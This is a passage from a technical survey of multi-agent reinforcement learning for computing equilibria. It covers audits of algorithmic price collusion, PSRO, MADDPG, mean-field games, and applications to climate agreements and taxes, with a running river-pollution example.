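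They also tested for equilibrium. In about half of the runs, both firms played best responses in the states they reached. The average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2 per cent of profit in those states and 1.8 per cent over all 225 states. They very rarely found a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked this result in 2026. They trained 1,024 pairs of firms, then switched off learning and exploration. The forced undercut had the same effect as in the original study. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both firms went back to their previous prices or price cycle in 98 per cent of pairs. The undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

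They then fixed each firm's policy in turn and solved the other's 225-state problem exactly. The best deviation raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and by up to 94 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were playing a best response, and both firms were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs, so the other 1,023 pairs were not equilibria.

A variation on the river game shows how a longer deviation can save money when a one-period deviation loses it. Suppose plant 1's strategy is to always treat. Its neighbour responds to the first dump by dumping for one period, then treats forever, whatever plant 1 does. If plant 1 dumps once and then returns to treating, it pays 1 + 0.9·5 + 0.81·20 = 21.7, compared with 20 if it always treats. If it keeps dumping, it pays only 1 + 0.9·4 + 0.81·10 = 12.7.

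This may also explain most of the gap between 17.5 per cent and the small losses in the original paper. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read those losses as the gain from charging a different price once and then returning to the firm's own policy. Calvano and colleagues describe solving linear equations, which fits this reading because the equations for a full best response aren't linear. But they also call the resulting policies best responses, so the point isn't settled. If this reading is right, single gains of around 1.8 per cent are compatible with a total gain of 17.5 per cent, because at γ = 0.95 a plan that departs repeatedly can gain up to 20 times as much as the best single departure.

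Training also explains some of the difference. The audit stopped every run after two million periods and regularly restarted play from random prices, whereas Calvano and colleagues let each run continue until the policies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs using Calvano and colleagues' procedure. The one-period undercut was unprofitable in all five, but the best deviation gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the audit covers only one market with tabular Q-learning.

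### What the response to a deviation reveals

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also question whether the rival's price cut is a punishment. When they forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction in the same market. They point out that an equilibrium can include such a reaction, although nobody has documented it in human cartels.

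In 89 per cent of the audited pairs, play led to the same prices or price cycle from all 225 states, so the firms would have returned to their old prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found something similar in 92 per cent of their runs, but drew a different conclusion because, after a small undercut, both firms first lowered their prices even further. They found this hard to explain as a mechanical return to a resting point.

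Neither observation shows whether the policies use punishment. Two policies that react only to last period's prices can jump anywhere on the grid before they settle, so a further drop may not be a punishment. A return from every state is also compatible with punishment. For example, two plants that use win-stay, lose-shift return to mutual treatment from all four states within two periods, and their strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which neither plant gains by dumping. The best-response calculation is therefore the audit's strongest evidence.

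den Boer and colleagues had made a related objection with a pair of policies that looks collusive but isn't an equilibrium. On the river, it amounts to a single rule: both plants dump if plant 1 dumped alone last period, and otherwise both treat. If a modeller forces plant 1 to dump, both plants dump in the next period and then go back to treating. Plant 1's cost rises from 20 to 20.8, exactly as under win-stay, lose-shift. But plant 2 can dump forever without any reaction, which cuts its cost from 20 to 10. The modeller would have to force each plant to deviate in turn to notice this.

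With two prices there are only 256 pairs of policies, so den Boer and colleagues could identify every equilibrium. In 1,000 runs, 41 per cent ended with both firms using win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 per cent with grim trigger and 3.6 per cent with the low price in every state. The other 53 per cent ended with policies that weren't an equilibrium. Both firms charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs in which at least one firm could have gained by deviating. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but argues that this takes too long for the extra profit to matter much to a firm that discounts the future.

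Frick describes the high prices set by neural-network agents as mutual best responses in the 36 per cent of tests where a one-period undercut wasn't profitable. Where it was, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent. These figures don't establish an equilibrium, because the audited Q-learners passed the one-period test far more often and longer deviations could still bring large gains. With exploration switched off, each of Frick's policies depends on just two prices, so a modeller could put these prices on a fine grid and compute a nearly exact best response.

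### Re-matching agents from different runs

Another test pairs agents that did not train together. Calvano and colleagues did this with learning switched on, so the firms could adapt to their new partners. Eschenbaum and co-authors switched learning off and used a grid of 20 prices. When they paired firms from runs that differed only in their random numbers, prices fell on average to the single-period equilibrium. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each policy had become too specialised to its training partner.

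Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matches between their frozen firms. The collusion index, which is 0 at the single-period equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both firms came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so different price levels weren't the only cause. The firms also reacted differently to other prices, and most matches started away from the prices they were used to.

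The original pairs may be equilibria even if they score low in this test. Suppose one plant uses win-stay, lose-shift and its new neighbour uses grim trigger. Each policy forms a subgame-perfect equilibrium when both plants use it. If both plants treated in the last period, the new pair also treats forever. But if both dumped, the first plant treats every other period while its neighbour always dumps. The first plant then pays 45.3, when it could pay 40 by always dumping, so the new pair is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because agents can combine policies from different equilibria and still have an equilibrium.

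Re-matching therefore tests whether an agent can cooperate with partners it hasn't met, and the result depends on what the agents remember. When Eschenbaum and co-authors let each firm react only to its own last price, prices stayed high after re-matching. But a firm that ignores its rival's price can't punish an undercut, so policies that do well in this test must still be checked with the best-response calculation.

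## Handling many agents and large state spaces

Most of the methods so far use a table with a row for every state, and that table grows very quickly with the number of agents. In the pricing game, each firm chooses among 15 prices and remembers every firm's last price, so a game with N firms has 15ᴺ states. Each firm's Q-table has 15 entries per state, or 15ᴺ⁺¹ in total.

| Firms | States | Q-table entries per firm | States if firms only count how many charged each price |
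| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 225 | 3,375 | 120 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 50,625 | 680 |
| 5 | 759,375 | 11.4 million | 11,628 |
| 10 | 5.8 × 10¹¹ | 8.6 × 10¹² | 1,961,256 |

With ten firms, a program making a million updates per second would need 100 days to update every entry in one firm's table once. Recording only how many firms charged each price makes ten firms manageable, but 100 firms would still have about 3 × 10¹⁷ states. These counts also don't identify which rival cut its price.

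Richer models reach the limit sooner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes an industry model with investment and mergers in which exact dynamic programming fails beyond two or three firms. Some economists still use a table of values but estimate them only for states that play keeps returning to, an approach called experience-based equilibrium. Firms may then misjudge deviations that lead to other states.

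A modeller can also replace the table with a neural network, compute the equilibrium from a short list of policies, or replace the other agents with their distribution. The network's estimates will be wrong in some states, the short list may omit a policy that matters, and the distribution doesn't show what any single agent does.

### Networks in place of tables

A network takes the state as input and returns a value for each action. For ten firms, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,839 weights, while a table would have 8.6 trillion entries. The network needs far fewer because it uses the same weights in every state, so an update in one state also changes the values in others.

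Function approximation can eliminate an equilibrium. Suppose a plant on the river approximates its Q-values, which it minimizes, by a constant plus one term for each plant's last action. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the exact values for treating are 20 when the last actions matched and 24.8 when they differed, and those for dumping are 20.8 and 22. The best fit over the four states is 22.4 for treating and 21.4 for dumping, whatever happened last period. The plant would therefore always dump, even though the approximation was fitted to the correct values of a cooperative equilibrium. A hidden layer with enough units can represent the effect of whether the last actions matched, but training may not find the right weights.

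Training is also less stable, because each update changes the network used to compute the targets. A common remedy is to compute the targets with a second copy of the network, called the target network, which is updated slowly to track the first. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case.

### A critic that sees every action

In actor-critic learning, only the actor is needed once training is over. The critic can therefore use information that the agents won't have when they play. Lowe and co-authors used this in 2017 in multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG. Each agent has an actor μᵢ(oᵢ), which turns its own observation into an action, and a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), which receives all the observations x and all the actions. One update works as follows:

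1. Draw past transitions from a memory that stores everyone's observations, actions and costs.
2. Move agent i's critic towards cᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′), where target copies of the actors choose the next actions and a target copy of the critic values them.
3. Change agent i's actor in the direction that lowers Qᵢ, holding the other agents' actions fixed.

Zhong, in *Solving Markov Equilibrium Games by Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the critic can learn from old transitions even after the policies change, because it takes every agent's actions as input. Its target can still change, as with the joint-action tables described earlier.

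The two plants that adjust a pollution level show how the actor learns. Suppose plant 1's critic already has the correct equilibrium values:

Q₁ = x² + u₁² + 1.103(x + u₁ + u₂)²

If x = 1 and both plants remove 0.2, the derivative with respect to u₁ is −0.4 + 2.206·0.6 = 0.92. With a step size of 0.1, plant 1 raises its share k₁ from 0.2 to 0.292. The derivative is zero when both shares are 0.344, the equilibrium found earlier.

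Multi-agent PPO combines MADDPG's division of information with proximal policy optimisation. Its critic estimates the value of the whole situation. The actors learn as in ordinary actor-critic methods, except that the training objective stops rewarding changes to an action's probability beyond a limit, often 20 per cent, in one update. Unlike MADDPG's actors, they can randomise.

The critic's input grows only linearly with the number of agents, but the earlier convergence theorems no longer apply. Gradient dominance can fail when a network represents the policy, because a better policy may exist even though no small change in the weights leads towards it. The network may also be unable to represent the best policy, and the critic may be wrong about joint actions that the agents rarely tried.

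Zhong tested MADDPG on two firms that choose how much to produce and pay a quadratic cost for changing their output. Linear demand makes this a linear-quadratic game with a known equilibrium. The learned policies sometimes matched it and sometimes diverged. Zhong used very small networks, with two hidden layers of four units, so other settings might work better. Zhong didn't judge the policies by the firms' profits, because joint profits are highest when the firms act as a monopoly, which isn't the equilibrium.

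### Building an equilibrium from a list of policies

Population methods avoid the problem of opponents changing during training by training one best response at a time against fixed opponents. Fictitious play, introduced earlier for single-period games, also works with whole policies. In each round, an agent trains a best response to the average of the opponent's earlier policies, then adds it to its own average. To play the average, it draws one of its past policies at the start of the game and follows it throughout. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the averages approaches zero.

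Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) replace the equal weights with an equilibrium:

1. Give each agent a list with one policy, such as random play.
2. Simulate every combination of listed policies and record the agents' discounted costs. The result is a small single-period game in which an action is the choice of a policy.
3. Find an equilibrium of the small game, which gives each agent a mixture over its list.
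4. For each agent, train a best response to the others' mixtures.
5. Stop if no best response lowers its agent's cost. Otherwise, add the new policies to the lists and return to step 2.

If the loop stops and the best responses are exact, the mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of the full game, because step 4 searches all policies and not only the listed ones. Since the small game was in equilibrium, a policy that lowers an agent's cost in step 4 can't already be on that agent's list. Every further round therefore adds a new policy, so the loop must stop if there are finitely many. This argument holds for any costs and any number of agents, but step 3 is easy only in two-player zero-sum games, where a linear program solves it. If a trained learner supplies the best responses, the loop may also stop because the learner failed to find a better policy.

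In the river example, suppose each plant chooses among the 16 policies with one period of memory and starts with random play. The best response to random play is to always dump. Always dumping is also the equilibrium of the small game with these two policies, and no other policy is a better response to it, so the loop ends at a cost of 40. If both plants start with grim trigger, the loop ends immediately at a cost of 20. Step 5 compares costs only from the starting state, so the loop also ends immediately if both plants start with tit-for-tat, even though tit-for-tat isn't subgame-perfect.

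An opponent that plays a mixture of policies draws its policy only once, so an agent can infer from the opponent's play which policy it drew. A best response may therefore need a longer memory than any policy in the mixture.

The list of strategies can become very long. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any rule that chooses the mixture using only the small game's payoffs, and for any number M, there is a zero-sum game with M strategies in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all M strategies first. In some of these games, a rule that used the full game's payoffs would need only a few rounds.

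Zhang and colleagues' own method trains several candidate policies per round. It estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be after adding each candidate, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. On Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards, the estimated exploitability after 154 million steps of play was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for standard PSRO and 0.132 for the best competing variant, all averaged over four runs. They leave games with more agents or general costs to future work, because their exploitability measure is harder to compute there.

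Population methods help more with many states than with many agents. If ten agents have five policies each, step 2 requires simulating 9.8 million combinations. If the agents are identical and share one list of policies, only 1,001 of these combinations are distinct.

### The comparison with plain policy gradients

Each round of a population method requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Researchers accepted this extra computation because ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without converging, as with the plant and the inspector. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) tests whether the extra computation is justified.

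One study tested seven algorithms on five two-player zero-sum games: a version of Liar's Dice and four variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, but programs written for the study compute exploitability exactly in under two minutes. The study tried 50 settings for each algorithm, then reran the best five with new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

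PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, although it sometimes found an equilibrium in one of the Hex games. A neural version of fictitious play matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse. The three plain policy-gradient methods, including PPO, had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well.

The likely reason is a term that rewards randomness. One of the three methods, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the new policy π to minimise

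expected cost + α·(distance from a reference policy) + (1/η)·(distance from the current policy)

The reference policy is often uniform play, and η is a step size. PPO has similar components, but researchers usually run it with less randomness. In the game between the plant and the inspector, the plain gradient steps described earlier increase the distance from equilibrium by 2 per cent per update. With the standard randomness term added at a weight of 0.1, the distance shrinks by 2 per cent per update. The equilibrium of that game is uniform. In games where it is not, the term shifts the solution, so the modeller has to reduce α over time or accept a small bias.

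Rudolph and colleagues stress that they haven't settled the question. Four of their games are similar, they tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious play, and longer runs might change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues' newer method did better than older versions of PSRO, but they didn't compare it with plain policy gradients in self-play. All these results come from zero-sum games, so they are weak evidence about which method would find a cooperative equilibrium on the river. For a zero-sum game, a well-tuned policy-gradient method is the less demanding one to try first.

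### Replacing the other agents with their distribution

If there are many similar agents, each one may need to account only for how many others are in each state. Mean-field methods take the limit of infinitely many agents. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Actor-Critic Provably Finds Nash Equilibria of Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games*, point out that this avoids the exponential growth of the joint state and action spaces.

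Let x now be one agent's own state and m(x) the share of agents in that state. The agent's cost c(x, a, m) and the probability p(y | x, a, m) of moving to state y depend on the others only through m. A single agent is too small to affect m, so if m stays constant, the agent has an ordinary one-agent problem:

Q(x, a) = c(x, a, m) + γ Σ_y p(y | x, a, m) min over b of Q(y, b)

Its solution gives a best policy π for that m. If everyone uses π, the shares stay constant only if

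m(y) = Σₓ Σₐ m(x) π(a | x) p(y | x, a, m)

In *Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2019) define a mean-field equilibrium as a pair (π, m) in which the policy π is optimal given the distribution m, and m results from π.

For example, suppose a very large number of plants each have a filter that is working or broken. A working filter breaks with probability 0.2 per period. A plant with a broken filter pays a charge equal to m, the share of plants with broken filters, and can pay 1 to have it working next period. With γ = 0.9, a broken filter that the plant never repairs costs m/0.28 more in discounted charges than a working one. Repairing is worthwhile if 0.9·m/0.28 exceeds 1, so plants are indifferent at m = 0.311. In the mean-field equilibrium, the share stays at this level because each plant with a broken filter repairs it with probability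 0.2·0.689/0.311 = 0.44, which makes repairs balance breakdowns.

The obvious algorithm alternates between the two conditions by finding the best policy for the current m, computing the m it leads to, and repeating, but here it cycles forever. If m starts at 0.5, every plant repairs and m falls to 1/6. Then no plant repairs and m rises to 1, which makes every plant repair again. Moving m only part of the way each time, in steps that shrink as in fictitious play, makes it converge to 0.311.

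Anahtarci and colleagues rule out such jumps by assuming that the best action changes smoothly with m and that each round of the algorithm shrinks any existing error to a fixed fraction κ of its size. If each round also adds an estimation error of at most ε, the total error stays below about ε/(1 − κ). They can therefore replace exact calculation with learning, repeatedly estimating the Q-values from sampled transitions and then estimating the new distribution.

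The condition requires, among other things, that two agents in different states who take the same action share more than two thirds of their next-state probabilities. One of its terms grows with 1/(1 − γ), so the condition is harder to meet when agents are patient. Anahtarci and colleagues call it restrictive but say they can't prove that learning converges without it. Fu and colleagues prove convergence for linear-quadratic games in which the agents react weakly enough to the average state. Their algorithm alternates actor-critic learning with updates of that average, and its error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Their agents minimise long-run average cost rather than discounted cost.

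### The error with N agents

*Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, 2016) proves that, under continuity conditions, the mean-field policy is nearly an equilibrium in games with a large but finite number of agents. For any ε > 0, if there are enough agents and all use the policy, none can lower its discounted cost by more than ε by switching to another policy that depends only on its own state and the time step.

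In the filter example, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of plants. A plant's own broken filter raises the share of broken filters by 1/N, which the mean-field calculation ignores. The plant's expected charge is therefore 0.311 + 0.689/N, slightly above the point of indifference, so it would do better to repair every time. A plant that starts with a broken filter saves about 1.2/N by doing so. With ten plants, the saving is 0.12 out of a discounted cost of about 3.4, and with 100 it is 0.012.

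The error shrinks more slowly if a plant can observe the actual share, which fluctuates around 0.311 by about 0.46/√N, or 0.046 with 100 plants. The plant could then save money by repairing only when the share is high, and the possible saving shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The same slower rate is typical when the costs don't change smoothly with the distribution.

### Games that do not fit

With two or three agents, each one's influence on the others is too large to ignore. If agents differ but fall into a few large groups, the modeller can track one distribution per group. This approach doesn't suit a market with one dominant firm, because that firm changes the distribution by itself.

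A mean-field approximation loses retaliation even when the agents are numerous and identical. Suppose 100 plants share a river, and each treats its waste as long as nobody dumped last period. If one plant dumped, all the others would punish it, and that threat could deter it. In the mean-field limit, one plant's dump doesn't change the distribution, so nothing deters it. A mean-field calculation for the river game would therefore return dumping. This error matters less if agents make mistakes. If each of the 100 plants dumps by accident in 1 per cent of periods, at least one dumps in 63 per cent of periods, so cooperation would soon collapse despite the threat.

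### An economy of households

The stationary fixed point also fails if a shock hits everyone at once, because the distribution then keeps changing and becomes part of the state. This happens in the Krusell–Smith model, a standard test case in macroeconomics. Infinitely many households decide how much to save while facing random changes in their own income and in the productivity of the whole economy. Their total savings are the economy's capital, which determines wages and the return on saving. To forecast these prices, a household would in principle need to know how wealth is distributed across all the others.

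Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, let households react only to their own wealth and income, current productivity and current prices, so the policy is small enough to store in a table. The program simulates typically 512 possible histories of the economy and tracks the full wealth distribution in each. It then changes the policy in the direction that raises the households' discounted utility, treating the simulated prices as fixed because no household is large enough to affect them. It repeats these steps until the table stops changing.

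With a discount factor of 0.95, this took about 440 rounds and 57 seconds on one A100 GPU, averaged over ten runs. Yang and colleagues compared the results with those of DeepHAM, a deep-learning method whose households react to the whole distribution. Given the same starting distribution and shocks, the two methods produced almost identical paths for total consumption and capital. Because DeepHAM is itself an approximation, they also tested their method on a simpler savings problem in which prices follow a known random process. Its policies nearly matched those from standard dynamic programming.

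The result is an equilibrium only among policies that ignore the wealth distribution. In a related model, letting households also remember last period's price hardly changed their behaviour, which suggests that households in that model lose little from the restriction. The policies are least reliable for very rich households, which the simulations rarely produce. With only 24 simulated histories, the policies for these households differed noticeably between runs.

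## Using a computed equilibrium to make a claim about real agents

If two policies for the river pass the best-response test, they are an equilibrium of the game in the program. To claim that two real plants will behave this way, a modeller also needs evidence about how the plants decide and learn.

### Solver or model of behaviour

Researchers use the same learning code to compute equilibria and to model how firms, people or AI systems learn. Only the final policies matter when computing an equilibrium, but the path to them also matters when modelling behaviour.

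Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that papers often mix up these purposes, which they called computational and descriptive. For computation, they accepted a rule that is merely quick to program. For description, they asked for strong evidence that the agents learn this way, such as laboratory experiments. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that economists mainly want to predict whether play will resemble an equilibrium, and which one. They agreed that convergence alone doesn't make a learning rule worth studying. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that the field includes problems that game theory can't usefully frame.

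A learning run can succeed as a way to find an equilibrium but fail as a forecast of what real agents would do. With the optimistic starting values from the section on settings, two plants that share a Q-table dump for 46 periods, alternate for eight and then treat forever. The run succeeds as a solver because it finds an equilibrium with a discounted cost of 20. Read as a forecast, with each period a year, it means that the plants would dump every year for the first 46 years. Counted from the first period, each plant's discounted cost is 39.9, compared with 40 if it had never learned to cooperate.

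A learning process that would fail as a solver can still reproduce how real agents behave. Rawat describes a model by Kaplowitz of households that don't know their risk of losing their jobs. They start with the optimal spending rule, and learning from experience for fifty quarters moves them away from it. Their errors reproduce a pattern in real data, where unemployed households that used to have few assets spend about 50 cents of each extra dollar and those that used to have more spend about 34. The gap is about 16 cents in the data and about 20 in the simulation.

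The modeller must also choose the right game. Fudenberg and Levine point out that if agents in a large enough population meet a new partner at random each period, they have almost no reason to influence anyone's future play. Plants matched this way would gain almost nothing by retaliating, so a cooperative equilibrium between two fixed neighbours would not apply to them.

### Choosing an algorithm is a move in a game

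A strategy in a repeated game turns the history of play into an action. A learning rule does the same, so a firm that picks a learning rule is picking a strategy. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with a game that, restated in costs, looks like this:

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays Left | Agent 2 plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Down | 3, 4 | 1, 5 |

Each pair of costs lists agent 1's cost first. Playing Down lowers agent 1's cost by 1 whatever agent 2 does, so an ordinary learner settles on it. Agent 2 then learns to play Left, and agent 1's cost is 3. If agent 1 keeps playing Up instead, agent 2 learns to play Right, and agent 1's cost is only 2, so agent 1 has a higher cost when it is the better learner.

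Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, computed equilibria among such choices for the pricing game with 15 prices. Each firm chooses a type of pretrained policy and how fast it goes on learning:

1. Pairs of Q-learners played 500 training games, which produced 1,000 policies.
2. Luo and colleagues sorted the policies by their profit with their training partner and against a best-responding opponent. "Colluding" policies did well only with their partner, "robust colluding" policies did well in both tests, and "less colluding" policies earned little with their partner.
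3. They combined these groups with three learning rates and added an untrained Q-learner with random starting values, for a total of ten choices.
4. They drew one policy for each choice and let every pair play 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. No policy met its own training partner.
5. They repeated this for 40 sets of policies and computed the equilibria among the ten choices.

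When both firms had a unit cost of 1, one equilibrium was for both to choose a colluding policy with the fastest learning rate. Their profit gain, measured as in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, was about 70 per cent. In a mixed equilibrium that put about half its weight on that choice and the rest on robust colluding policies, the profit gain was about 50 per cent.

With unit costs of 1 and 0.8, the lower-cost firm chose only less collusive policies, and collusion broke down. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of about 76 per cent with an even larger cost difference, but their firms used identical learning settings. Shorter play and more pessimistic starting values moved firms towards robust policies. When Luo and colleagues let firms choose their starting values as well, the original collusive choice was no longer an equilibrium. An equilibrium among ten algorithms may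 therefore disappear when more algorithms are added.

They found the same sensitivity with upper confidence bound (UCB) learning, which picks the action with the highest average profit plus a bonus for rarely tried actions. UCB policies colluded more than Q-learners did. But once firms could choose an untrained Q-learner against UCB policies, it became part of the equilibria, even though it was a poor choice against other Q-learners.

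For language models, each choice combined a prompt with a record of earlier play. Luo and colleagues tested six choices with GPT-5 mini, using four prices and 50 rounds. Two were pure equilibria, both with profits close to the monopoly level. One gave the model a history of play against tit-for-tat and advised it to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other gave it a history of play against a robust Q-learning policy and no advice. With neither history nor advice, the model charged the competitive price unless play started at collusive prices. The margins of error were wide, and newer models may behave differently.

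Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among the pretrained pairs. So an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms is not necessarily a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the pricing game.

### Designers who pay for learning

Luo and colleagues treated pretraining as free, whereas Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, counted the profit lost while learning. Each designer chose a learning rate, a constant exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner. Ten values for each setting gave 1,000 possible designs and a million pairs. The firms sold identical products at one of seven prices, and customers bought from the cheaper firm. Carissimo and colleagues ran 40 simulations of 40,000 rounds for every pair and scored each design by its average profit over the whole run.

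Carissimo and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of about 0.28 and γ = 0.22. Prices fluctuated, and profits were only slightly above the competitive level. They concluded that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and they consider such coordination explicit collusion.

The γ of 0.22 is a setting of the program and doesn't measure its owner's patience, because the program was scored on undiscounted profit. When Carissimo and colleagues scored only the final policies, the equilibrium moved to γ = 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.44. Losses from exploration during learning don't count towards that score, and they don't matter to a modeller who uses learning as a solver.

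They also argue that letting exploration decline over time, as Calvano and colleagues did, isn't a rational design. But their simulations didn't test this, because the simulated designers could choose only constant exploration rates.

The two studies differ in their products, prices and available algorithms, so we can't tell from them why only one found collusive equilibria. The cost of training is a plausible reason. Both studies also assume that designers reach an equilibrium in their choice of algorithms. Fudenberg and Levine object that a theory of learning should explain why anyone's play would be in equilibrium rather than assume it.

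### Advice on climate agreements

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) tests how penalties affect climate agreements. Four identical countries play one round per year from 2016 to 2085. They propose commitments to each other, accept or reject them, and then choose how much to cut emissions and invest in protection. A country that breaks an accepted commitment pays a penalty. Each country learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) at γ = 0.999.

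For medium climate damage, the countries' total cost, excluding penalties, was as follows in three runs per setting:

| Penalty | Total cost | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.2 to 89.5 | Countries free-ride |
| Low | 85.1 to 85.9 | Countries break 5 to 15 of 69 commitments |
| Medium | 85.3 to 85.6 | Countries keep all commitments |
| High | 85.7 to 88.5 | Countries avoid ambitious commitments |

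As a benchmark, Moll-Elsborg and colleagues set every country's effort to the same level, for a total cost of 87.1. When one country reduced its effort, its own cost fell from 21.78 to 21.69, while each other country's cost rose to 21.87. This confirms that a country gains by free-riding when all the others make an equal effort. But it doesn't test the learned policies. That would require computing each country's best response to the other countries' learned policies.

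The known final year may also matter because, as in the river example, it weakens threats of later retaliation. An open-ended game might therefore need smaller penalties. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call their work a proof of concept that supports qualitative statements about mechanisms, not predictions about countries.

A richer model, RICE-N, adds regional economies, trade and tariffs. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022), each region is a separate agent that negotiates with the others before acting. Rawat reports that a climate club that put tariffs on non-members sustained itself in later experiments, but the researchers didn't say which kind of equilibrium the regions had reached.

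### Advice on taxes

The AI Economist trains a government to set taxes while simulated citizens learn how much to work. In a first test, on a one-period economy with a known formula for the best tax, it matched the formula to within statistical noise, according to Rawat. In a more complex economy with four citizens, its taxes scored 8 per cent higher on a measure of total welfare than taxes based on that formula, and 12 per cent higher on equality multiplied by productivity. The first test supports the method as a solver. The second result also depends on the measure of welfare and on how the simulated citizens can respond to taxes, and real taxpayers may be able to respond in other ways.

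*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) added competition between governments. Each government sets taxes and public spending, households choose how much to work and save, and capital moves towards groups with lower capital taxes. The training method introduces this competition gradually. With two governments, it produced about 5 per cent less inequality of income and wealth than independent PPO, and 4.1 per cent higher average output.

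These gains don't show that the result is closer to an equilibrium. Competing governments might do better because they have learned to compete less, even if they aren't in equilibrium, as with two plants that always treat. A best-response test for each government would settle this.

### Changing the learning rule

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a learning rule that discourages retaliation. Their method, CURB, adds a penalty whenever an agent's policy depends on whether its rival defected. In costs, agent j pays

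cⱼ + λ·d

where λ is the strength of the penalty and d is the total variation distance between j's action probabilities after a defection and after cooperation. With two actions, this is simply the difference in the probability of dumping. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a plant that ignores its neighbour.

Suppose both plants use grim trigger and have always treated. Each now pays 2 + λ per period, although neither ever carries out its threat. A plant that switched to always treating would pay only 2, so grim trigger is no longer a best response. But if a plant would no longer retaliate, its neighbour can save by dumping.

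Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if λ is large enough, no equilibrium sustained by such threats is a fixed point of the modified Q-learning. The theorem covers two agents and requires a sufficiently accurate test for defection. Its bound on λ is conservative. In the river example, the bound requires λ to exceed 4, the full range of the stage costs, although any positive λ is enough to stop grim trigger from being a fixed point.

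The theorem doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because two firms that always charge the monopoly price incur no penalty. CURB therefore inserts artificial records in which a firm undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate. This step has no formal guarantee, but in the two-firm pricing game the full method lowered the profit gain from 88 to about 0.3 per cent. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the artificial records alone had little effect.

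For comparison, Sivachandran and Paleja trained firms under two rules that let a platform decide which seller customers see. After they removed the platform, the profit gain was 7 per cent for firms trained under one rule and 4 per cent for firms trained under the other. CURB also reduced collusion with three firms, with firms that choose quantities, and with neural networks.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, which assumes that colluding Q-learners have reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The audit of learned pricing found that they rarely reach any equilibrium. Firms that profit from collusion also have little reason to install CURB unless a regulator requires it. CURB could also do harm where cooperation benefits everyone. In the river example, it could double both plants' costs, so a regulator would have to choose carefully which behaviour to penalise.

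### What to report

Rawat's survey of macroeconomic applications shows that important checks are often missing. Several models have more than one equilibrium, and the starting values or training schedule determine which one appears, but the papers don't test alternatives. None of the papers varies the discount factor over a realistic range. "Convergence" usually means only that training stopped changing the policy.

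A reader needs at least the following to judge a computed equilibrium. The example uses the earlier 100 runs on the river. Of these, 60 ended with win-stay, lose-shift and the other 40 with always dump.

| Item | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game | Agents, actions, costs, information, starting state and any known last period | Two plants with stage costs from 1 to 5, no known last period, start after mutual treatment |
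| Solution concept | The kind of equilibrium and the deviations it rules out | Markov perfect equilibrium, with the last joint action as the state |
| Exploitability | The largest saving for any agent, the states tested, and whether the figure is exact or a lower bound | Exactly zero from all four states, with exploration off |
| Spread over runs | How often each outcome appeared, its cost, and the learning settings | 60 runs at a cost of 20 and 40 runs at 40, with the starting Q-tables and step size |
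| Sensitivity to γ | Where the equilibrium appears or disappears | Win-stay, lose-shift requires γ ≥ 1/2 |
| Sensitivity to memory | Results with less and, if feasible, more memory | Without memory, always dump is the only equilibrium |

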